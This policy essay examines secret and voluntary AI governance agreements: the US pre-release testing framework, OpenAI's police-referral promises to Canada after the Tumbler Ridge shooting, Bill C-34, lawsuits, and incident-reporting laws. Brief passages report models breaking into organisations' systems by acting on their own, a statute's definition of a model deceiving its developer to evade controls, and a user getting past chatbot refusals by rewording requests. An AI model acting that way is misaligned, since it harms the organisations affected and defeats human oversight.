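The government gave fuller reasons after a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, requested the text in August and sued on 1 September, as its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

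Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. They withheld the seven-page framework on the grounds of national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of presidential and internal discussions. Another 28 records, mostly emails, identify the "trusted partners" who may use a model before its release. Officials withheld these partly as confidential business information, because they had compiled the list of partners from the AI companies' customer lists.

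The objection to publishing customer lists is easy to understand. The national security exemption protects only classified information, so it is harder to reconcile with the August remark. Officials may have classified the text later, or the unnamed official may have been speaking imprecisely. A court could settle the question, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

Smaller developers complained that secrecy favours their larger competitors. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cited a source who said only a handful of companies were in the briefing room. However, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that "a variety of smaller companies" attended. Some small companies probably were there, but those not invited still cannot read the rules. Semafor's *White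 House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that uninvited companies could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

Developers may also be less free to refuse than "voluntary" suggests. Forlini notes that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market through export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models returned. A developer that knows this has good reason to cooperate with a review, and a small developer would need to know what cooperation would require.

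Developers of open models, which anyone can download, have a different complaint. The framework leaves their models out, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The title of Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, sums up this view. The exclusion could equally help open developers, since they face fewer obstacles before a release. Nobody has shown which effect is larger. Rothrock (2026), in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, supported the disclosure suit as head of Legion, a company that makes AI software for litigation lawyers.

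Critics of the secrecy disagree about much else. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). In Fortune, Nolan quotes a statement by Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, saying the framework amounted to a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Writing for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) criticised the framework in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. Seven weeks later, he gave the published accord qualified support.

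Members of Congress have had little more success than the public. Senate Democrats complained of "unpredictable" governance on the day of the August meeting (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). They were still pressing for the text two months later (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

### Does the Canadian deal regulate AI or its users?

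Canada published far more, but a deal can be public and still address the wrong problem. *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) argues that this one does. In February, Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, who teaches health ethics at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, had already blamed the lack of regulation in *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada's AI Regulation Failure* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026).

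He starts with OpenAI's decision not to call the police, made under rules that nobody outside the company could see. He thinks the institution failed because its reviewers answered only to a private company. He describes the new terms as the same unaccountable arrangement "with a faster trigger", since OpenAI still makes such decisions by its own rules but calls the police more readily.

He also objects that the arrangement addresses what users do and not how the chatbot is designed. OpenAI looks for threats in what people type and sends the worst cases to the RCMP. He calls this "the surveillance substitution" because a company's surveillance of its customers takes the place of a law on AI systems. Such a law would cover whether a model's replies encourage violent ideas, what tests the model must pass and who audits it.

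O'Leary's letter shows that Bélisle-Pipon overstates his second point, that questions about the model's behavior were absent from the negotiations. The letter covers local crisis support and de-escalation, and she also offered to work with the government on best practices for "AI model behavior in cases involving potential violence". Before Bélisle-Pipon wrote, Solomon had said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the model.

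Still, most of the letter supports him. All but one of its promises concern detecting, reporting or excluding users, and the offer on best practices is only an invitation to more talks. The letter does not commit OpenAI to testing whether ChatGPT helps someone plan an attack. If Mother Jones' later account of the chats is accurate, that was a serious omission.

The case for reporting threats also limits his argument. Even if a chatbot refuses every violent request, a determined person can still find a weapon and plan elsewhere. Police, relatives or doctors might stop that person if somebody warns them. If society expects a psychologist to act on a serious threat, it can reasonably expect some action from a company whose staff have read one.

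Bélisle-Pipon does not oppose referrals. He wants Parliament to set the threshold, with advice from mental health professionals, privacy experts and the police, and an independent body to assess flagged conversations. His disagreement with the deal is therefore mainly about who decides, and he is persuasive on that point. But an independent body would expose private conversations, most of them harmless, to more strangers, and it might have only hours to assess an imminent threat.

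### Privacy and people who seek help

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects to lowering the threshold, no matter who sets it. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues that a duty to report what people type would encourage companies to watch their customers more closely. Geist also doubts that the duty would be limited to chatbots. Technology companies carry text messages and emails and store documents, so the same reasoning could apply to almost everything anyone writes.

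His worry about low thresholds follows from how rare attackers are. In an invented example, software flags 10,000 users, of whom 10 are planning an attack. With a strict test, reviewers report 8 of the 10 to the police and, by mistake, 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100 people. With a looser test, they report 9 of the 10 and 3% of the others, or about 300 people. The looser test finds one more attacker but wrongly reports about 200 more people.

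Many people would accept that exchange to prevent a school shooting. Whether they should depends partly on what the police do with a name, since a phone call does much less harm than an armed visit. It also depends on how many people OpenAI flags, how many it reports, and how many referrals are mistaken. OpenAI has not published these figures.

Another problem is that the review of old cases Solomon announced applies a new standard to conversations that predate it. Someone who wrote a violent story in 2025 could not have known which test a reviewer would use on it in 2026. That may be justified where a life is at stake, but a privacy regulator could have advised ministers on this kind of question.

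Dufresne's own investigation dealt with the personal information OpenAI collected to train ChatGPT. In May, he announced that the company had at first collected too much, including sensitive information (Dufresne, 2026, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*). He considered the complaint "conditionally resolved" because of the changes OpenAI had made and its further promises. OpenAI must send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met all those commitments, according to *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds* (Bronskill and Karadeglija, 2026). Solomon obtained no such reporting schedule for the promises about police referrals.

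The effect on people who need help is the least understood part of the problem. Bélisle-Pipon argues that people tell chatbots about their distress because the conversation feels private and free of judgement. The most vulnerable may stop doing so if they think a company might report them. OpenAI's threshold concerns harm to others, so someone who mentions only suicide should not meet it, but a frightened user may not know that. Someone troubled by violent thoughts they would never act on has even more reason to keep quiet.

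This is plausible, but Bélisle-Pipon himself writes that nobody has studied the effect on help-seeking. Researchers could survey users about whether they know of the policy and whether it has changed what they write. OpenAI could also compare how often people raise violent thoughts before and after it publicises a change. A fall would be hard to interpret, though, because some people might have turned to a doctor instead. Until somebody does such work, any estimate of the harm, including the claim that it is negligible, has little support.

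### Rating voluntary commitments

The complaints about both countries concern who may see, question and overturn a decision. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses similar questions to rate six ways of governing AI, from American courts' use of sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of leading AI developers. Tony Rost, who runs the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Oregon, took six criteria from political theory and rated each case on each criterion as strong, adequate, strained or failing.

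| Criterion | What Rost asked | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does anyone justify decisions publicly, in terms those affected could accept? | Failing |
| Accountability | Can an independent body get information, demand explanations and impose consequences? | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct, restrict or stop the AI system? | Strained |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected effectively contest decisions? | Failing |
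| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the level where it can work? | Strained |
| Institutional resilience | Can the arrangement withstand the failure of one part? | Failing |

The voluntary commitments scored worst of the six. The US medical device regulator rated strong on accountability and corrigibility, largely because it publishes its decisions and can recall products.

Rost designed the criteria and gave all the ratings himself, and he acknowledges that another analyst might disagree. For example, he rated the UK's AI Safety Institute as failing on corrigibility because it cannot make a developer change anything, but gave voluntary commitments the better rating of strained because developers can correct their own models. Developers can also do that under the British arrangement. With only six cases, he also cannot tell whether the commitments did badly because AI is so capable or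 because they are voluntary.

Rost assessed the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the companies' own safety policies, but not the 2026 agreements. His accountability test gives mixed results when applied to them. Solomon could demand explanations from OpenAI, and the AI Safety Institute got access to OpenAI's protocols, but the letter attached no consequence to a breach, which Rost counts as failing. The Southeast Asian governments could block Grok again, so their agreements would probably rate as strained, with reliance on X's own assurances as the main weakness.

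He also argues that publication may not be enough. Disclosure restores oversight when a company has only hidden something that outsiders could understand. But if the company also writes the standard, applies it and interprets the result, outsiders can read everything and still have nobody to appeal to. The problem with the US testing framework is of the first kind, and publishing the framework would largely solve it. Publishing OpenAI's referral criteria would help critics, but the company would still control the criteria.

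### The case for closed negotiation

Supporters of the US framework argue that a voluntary scheme now is better than a mandatory one years later, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. That is a fair reason to ask companies to cooperate before Congress acts, but it does little to justify secrecy, since officials could have published the seven finished pages on the day they showed them to the companies.

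Security is a better reason for secrecy, because a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and an attacker who knew the tests could look for abilities the tests miss. But Trump's order already keeps the tests and threshold secret. The rest of the text reportedly covers topics such as storage, confidentiality and who counts as a developer of a covered model. Some of that might help a thief, but officials have not explained publicly why they could not remove those passages and release what is left.

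One argument for keeping talks private is that a company will admit more. It might tell a minister how often its reviewers make mistakes, or describe a flaw it has not yet fixed, while a public hearing would bring only lawyers and prepared statements. But privacy does not guarantee candour. Schneier notes in *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* that an OpenAI representative met privately with British Columbia's government after the shooting and did not mention the flagged account. The representative may not have known about it, because police did not name the shooter until the day of the meeting.

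Large companies have praised the clarity the framework was supposed to bring. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said it could provide "defined criteria, timelines" and a safe, quick route to release, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). If the leaks are accurate and the framework leaves its main terms undefined, publishing it would have exposed that weakness early.

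### Ways to open an agreement to scrutiny

Most of these benefits come from holding the talks in private, not from keeping the final agreement secret. Governments could therefore negotiate privately and still publish what they agree, with test details or customers' names in a confidential annex. A published text would let companies that were not invited follow the same rules, and those that were invited would not have to rely on memory.

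Legislators could also see the annex. A US law of 1972 requires the executive to send Congress the text of international agreements that have not gone through the Senate as treaties, and sensitive ones can go to committees in confidence. The same rule could apply to agreements with AI companies. Canada tables treaties in the House of Commons and normally waits 21 sitting days before ratifying them. That delay would be too long after a shooting, but Solomon could have accepted OpenAI's promises at once and tabled them within a week. Members of Parliament could then have questioned him before he negotiated further.

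Governments can also consult after signing an agreement. A minister could give the privacy commissioner, victims, users and rival companies 60 days to comment on a provisional text, then take their objections back to the company. Companies might resist reopening terms they thought were final, so the minister would need to announce at the start that there will be a second round of negotiations.

Some information should be published regularly, whatever the agreement contains. Geist proposes that companies disclose their standards for escalating a case and publish yearly totals of their disclosures to governments and police. Yearly totals would not identify anyone or show a dangerous user how to avoid detection. In a transcript published by the Government of Canada, a witness before a House of Commons committee called for an AI transparency act and cited OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge as an example.

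For changes to a promise, Rost recommends borrowing from American medical device regulation, which lets a manufacturer agree in advance on the changes it may make to an AI device without a new review. OpenAI could likewise remain free to adjust its software but be required to notify an outside body before narrowing the grounds for calling the police.

An expiry date would make somebody revisit the agreement after news coverage has faded. But a useful promise could lapse when few people are paying attention. To prevent this, the company could agree to keep its safeguards in place until the minister has published a review and decided whether to renew, change or end the agreement.

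## Whether agreements lead to law

A government that reviews an agreement can decide to replace it with a statute. Critics and defenders of post-incident agreements disagree about whether these agreements make a statute more or less likely.

### Two predictions

Critics expect an agreement to remove the pressure to legislate. A minister who has announced a success has less reason to spend a year on a contested bill, and the company can tell legislators that it has already fixed the problem. Giansante fears that Tumbler Ridge will lead only to apologies and commitments that fade before the next preventable harm.

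Defenders of these agreements see them as drafts for legislation. In their view, the company tries out a rule, officials learn what works, and the legislature then imposes it on everyone. The signatories of the White House accord hinted at this when they wrote that it might make sense to codify their steps "over time".

The critics' view would be supported if a minister cited a company's promises as a reason to drop or postpone a bill, or if a bill left out the subject of those promises. A statute that adopted an agreement's terms and added a penalty would support the defenders. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a bill may have been in preparation before the incident, and a new scandal can restore pressure that an agreement had relieved. Both predictions can also come true if a law passes quickly but is lenient on whatever the company has already promised to do.

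### Canada's digital safety bill

The title of Bélisle-Pipon's critique of the Canadian deal said that OpenAI's bid to avoid regulation was working. On 10 June 2026, about fifteen weeks after O'Leary's letter, the government introduced a bill that would regulate chatbots.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and give operators of large social media and chatbot services a duty to act responsibly. It defines a chatbot service as a publicly accessible AI system that converses in a human-like way and can simulate a sustained relationship with a user, a description that fits ChatGPT. The cabinet has yet to set the minimum number of users that determines whether the duty applies to ChatGPT, but a minimum that excluded it would defeat the bill's purpose.

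The bill is weaker on police referral. Section 17 requires the commission to issue guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that somebody will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because the risk need not be imminent. But the operator's listed duties do not include following the guidelines, so failing to notify the police would not by itself break the law.

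The cabinet might be able to close this gap without a new bill. Section 52 would require chatbot operators to take any measures that regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone. A regulation could perhaps require operators to call the police, although a company would probably argue that Parliament had chosen guidelines for that purpose.

Comparing the bill with O'Leary's five promises gives a rough test of whether her letter served as a draft.

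| Promise in OpenAI's letter | Nearest provision in Bill C-34 | Binding on the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the referral criteria | The commission writes guidelines; the company must disclose any criteria it uses | Disclosure only |
| Set up police contact points | Guidelines on what to send the RCMP and how | No |
| Direct users to local crisis support | The chatbot must break off and direct the user to a service staffed by people | Yes |
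| Detect repeat violators | None specific to banned users | No |
| Review automated detection thresholds | None specific; the company must assess how well its safety measures work | Partly |

The bill also goes beyond the letter in other ways. Operators would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot encourages violence, which none of O'Leary's promises covered. They would also have to tell the commission how many times they had notified the police, which agencies they had told and in what circumstances. The published version would leave out the circumstances and anything that could prejudice an investigation, but it could usually include the total number of notifications, one of the figures missing from O'Leary's offer of "transparency".

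The overlap gives the defenders some support. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, arcanistzed points out that the previous online harms bill had no separate framework for chatbots and thinks Tumbler Ridge had a major influence on the new one. But ministers were already drafting an online harms bill in February, and earlier suicides had made crisis support an obvious subject for it. The use of "should" on police referral fits the critics' prediction better, but OpenAI's promises may not be the cause, because the government had already backed away from a reporting duty in 2021.

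GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* gives the bill's maximum penalty as C$20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater, while an opinion article in the Epoch Times gives 3%. The figures probably differ because the bill has separate provisions for administrative penalties and for offences. Its penalty regime also includes a procedure for undertakings, so a future promise like O'Leary's could have a statutory basis.

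The House debated the bill for three days in October and sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). By 5 December only one day of testimony remained. The committee will consider amendments in the new year, and the governing Liberals have the votes to decide which ones pass (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The bill must then pass the House and the Senate, and its main provisions take effect only when the cabinet orders it. Geist counts dozens of key issues the government has left to later regulations.

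Marc Miller, the minister responsible, invoked Tumbler Ridge before the committee, but the loudest arguments there were about how to define hate speech and whether to ban social media accounts for children under 16. Giansante writes that chambers of commerce in Tumbler Ridge and Prince George had asked for a similar ban on AI tools, but Van Rootselaar was too old for it to have affected her in the months before the attack. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian AI safety group, called the chatbot provisions an important first step but said their value depends on the details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). If members spend their remaining time on the age ban, they might never ask why the commission will only advise companies on calling the police.

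### British Columbia's requests and the California lawsuits

British Columbia has asked the federal government for more than the bill offers. In a public statement, the province called for national standards that cover every AI company and include "clear reporting thresholds" (Government of British Columbia, 2026). In November, Niki Sharma, then attorney general, also asked for changes to the Criminal Code.

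Criminal liability would require Parliament to create a reporting duty or write a new offence. Under the code, a failure to act can be criminal negligence only if the law imposed a duty to act, and no statute required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar. C-34 contains offences, but failing to warn the police is not one of them. The federal government does not appear to have introduced an amendment in response to Sharma's request.

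The victims sued rather than wait for Parliament to legislate. On 29 April 2026, the law firm Edelson PC (2026) filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in federal court in northern California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The claims include negligence, wrongful death, product liability and aiding and abetting. Thirty more plaintiffs later joined, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

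The province brought its own case. Sharma announced on 7 July that it had hired lawyers in British Columbia and California, as Lee, in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI*, recounts. Lee considers the legal theory new and the obstacles real. On 21 September Sharma said the province had filed the suit in California, Weichel reported. (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) dates it to October, but the attorney general's own announcement is the better guide.)

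OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases on two grounds. In September it argued that they belong in British Columbia, because the witnesses and records are there and the shooting involves the province's policing, schools and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It also argues that it had no legal duty to alert the police. Under a rule that dates from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California decision, American psychotherapists can have a duty to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens, but OpenAI denies that a chatbot developer has the same duty. It filed the motion on duty weeks before the public version appeared on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). No ruling on either ground had been reported by then.

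The company also defended ChatGPT's conduct. By its count, the chatbot turned Van Rootselaar down over 1,800 times and urged her on over 500 occasions to seek professional help. OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. The refusals are consistent with Mother Jones' account that she got answers by rewording her requests. They also raise a question about the June decision and everything after it, because a user who triggers hundreds of refusals is easier to notice than one who triggers a few. However, a tally covering both accounts can't show what reviewers might have seen unless it includes dates.

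OpenAI can, without contradicting itself, promise a minister that it will report such users and tell a judge that it has no legal duty to do so. A voluntary promise therefore concedes little about a company's legal duties, which gives legislators a reason to act. If the court accepts OpenAI's argument, only a statute can create the duty. If it rejects the argument, judges will work out the duty case by case, and companies may prefer a statute that defines it clearly. OpenAI has made the same argument in a case over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

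The lawsuits have already led to a court order releasing some of the shooter's chats, something the February talks did not achieve. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all the chats sealed. OpenAI had cited the police investigation, but Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints publicly on 8 December, with narrow redactions for weapons instructions and living people. The complete logs remain sealed while the two sides negotiate over them.

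### The bills before Congress

In the United States, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most capable models as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model, none of which the accord does.

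Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, which closely matches what happened in the summer's break-ins. Under that rule, an organisation whose systems a model had entered would not have to prove that computer fraud law covers a model acting on its own.

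None of the three bills simply writes the accord's four layers into law, so there is little sign that Congress is using the accord as a draft. The accord also did not stop members from proposing stronger measures. It may still make any bill less likely to pass by giving a president who already opposed legislation an alternative, but nobody can separate that effect from his existing opposition. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

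The earlier federal record supports the critics. The Biden White House described its 2023 commitments as a stopgap until Congress could legislate, and more than three years later Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI. The defenders' best example is California. By 2025 the leading developers had pledged to write and publish policies for managing severe risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made this compulsory for large developers and lets the state fine a company that breaks its own policy. The legislators who passed it noted that publishing such policies was already good practice in the industry, but that companies did so unevenly.

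### Southeast Asia after the blocks

None of the three governments that blocked Grok appears to have turned X's or xAI's promises into a binding rule. Malaysia's Online Safety Act took effect on 1 January 2026, ten days before the block, so the agreement cannot have produced it. Before the scandal, Malaysian officials were already preparing a bill on AI, and Philippine legislators had proposed several on deepfakes. A law that grew out of those plans would be evidence for defenders of such agreements only if it contained some trace of the Grok promises, such as a duty to test image editors on photographs of real people.

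These governments also needed a new law less than Canada did. The Indonesian regulation that justified the first block remains in force. The promises addressed a lack of technical cooperation, which a statute would not have fixed any faster.

Canada's bill may do more about this kind of abuse than the countries that blocked Grok have done. It covers AI-made pictures that show an identifiable person as nude or "nearly nude", if viewers would probably take them for real and the person probably did not consent. It is unclear whether a bikini picture would count as nearly nude. A social media company would have to hide a picture covered by the bill from people in Canada within 24 hours of identifying it or receiving a user's complaint, unless it found the complaint baseless.

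### Laws that already require incident reports

SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both contain an incident reporting duty, a requirement to tell an authority about specified failures or harms within a set time. The AI Act has one such duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones.

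| | California's SB 53 | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most powerful general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Providers of the systems | Providers of the models |
| What | "Critical safety incidents" | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | The same kinds of serious incident, with possible fixes |
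| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | The national market regulator | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| By when | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Set by each member state | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

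The EU has agreed to delay its main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. The duty to report serious incidents involving powerful models has applied since August 2025, though the European Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. A code of practice, which companies may sign to help show compliance, sets reporting deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

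SB 53 would probably have covered none of the three incidents. Its definition of a critical safety incident has four parts. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of event. Two others require death or injury caused by a stolen model or by one that has escaped control. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

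The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed eight people and injured 27 others, according to Lee, which is below SB 53's catastrophic threshold however much ChatGPT contributed. The Grok images caused no deaths. The break-ins come closest to requiring a report under the law, because the models did things their developers had not intended. But no reported break-in injured anyone, and Anthropic found no concealment in the four it disclosed. A company could therefore have kept quiet about a break-in without violating SB 53.

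The European rules cover more, including lesser harms and harms that a model causes indirectly. Fake sexual images of people in the EU could breach privacy and data protection law, which protects fundamental rights, so xAI might well have had to report the Grok incident if its model counted as one of the most powerful. A break-in at a European organisation could also qualify if it did serious damage, and the code of practice treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable. It is less clear whether the duty covers a model still in testing and not yet released in Europe.

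The more important limit for Tumbler Ridge is that these laws apply after harm has happened, and preventing an attack takes a duty that applies earlier. In June 2025 OpenAI had a worrying account but no victim. Even a rule that covered every death would not have led to a warning to the RCMP, only to a report to Brussels after the shooting.

### Designing a duty to report dangerous users

In NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, argues that Tumbler Ridge shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves when the law could require them to report violent threats. The usual models for such a law are the reporting duties of banks and health professionals, which differ considerably from each other.

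A Canadian bank must report a transaction when it has reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering or terrorist financing. It sends the report to FINTRAC, a federal agency whose analysts look for patterns and pass information to the police only when it meets a legal test. The bank must not tip off the customer, and the law protects it from lawsuits over reports made in good faith. This system tolerates many mistaken suspicions because FINTRAC sorts them before any police officer acts.

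Health professionals report far fewer people and usually know them. Their duties vary by province and profession, and the law often permits a warning without requiring one. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a psychiatrist believed a man would attack women. The Supreme Court of Canada considered whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the harm would be serious and whether it was imminent. A therapist can answer those questions by talking to the patient again, while a reviewer at OpenAI has only the text, which may be fiction.

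A third precedent, closer to the technology, is the Canadian law that already obliges internet companies to report child sexual abuse material. That duty is easier to apply than a duty to report violent text would be, because the material is itself illegal, whereas a violent sentence may be a threat, a joke or a line from a novel.

C-34 uses the same low threshold as the banks, reasonable grounds to suspect, but has companies send their reports directly to the RCMP. It also does not require an operator to search for harmful content. That protects privacy, but if Parliament later makes reporting compulsory, a company could reduce its legal risk by searching less. Heavy penalties create the opposite danger, because a company that is fined for every attacker it misses but not for mistaken reports will report many people who pose no threat. The Epoch Times article argues that unclear duties and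 large fines would turn AI companies into intermediaries between users and the police. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effect on constitutional rights, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages.

A looser test also takes up police time. Suppose software flags 50,000 Canadian accounts a year, 20 of which belong to people planning an attack, and police spend ten hours on each report they receive.

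| Legal test (all figures invented) | Attackers reported, out of 20 | Other people reported | Share of reports that are correct | Police hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible and imminent threat | 8 | 50 | 14% | 580 |
| Credible threat, with no target or date needed | 14 | 500 | 2.7% | 5,140 |
| Any reasonable suspicion of a risk | 18 | 3,000 | 0.6% | 30,180 |

The middle test finds six more attackers than the strictest and wrongly reports 450 more people, or 75 for each additional attacker. The loosest test finds four more attackers than the middle one and wrongly reports another 2,500 people, or 625 for each. The ratio rises because the software has already found the obvious cases, and each looser test adds people whose messages look more like everyone else's.

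Police can catch fewer attackers under the loosest test than under the middle one. If they have only 5,000 hours, they can check 500 reports. That is nearly all the reports made under the middle test, including those on about 14 attackers. Under the loosest test it is one report in six, and officers choosing at random would reach about 3 of the 18 attackers. They would do better by starting with the most alarming reports, but they would then be doing the company's sorting with less information than the company has.

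An agency like FINTRAC could change these figures. Suppose trained staff read all 3,018 reports made under the loosest test and pass on 16 of the 18 attackers and 300 of the other 3,000 people. The police would then receive 316 reports, which is fewer than under the middle test but includes two more attackers. However, a public body would read the private conversations of 3,000 people who were never going to hurt anyone, so the law would have to limit how long it keeps them and what else it may use them for. C-34 has no such agency. Unless the commission's guidelines arrange for one, the RCMP will have to sort the reports itself.
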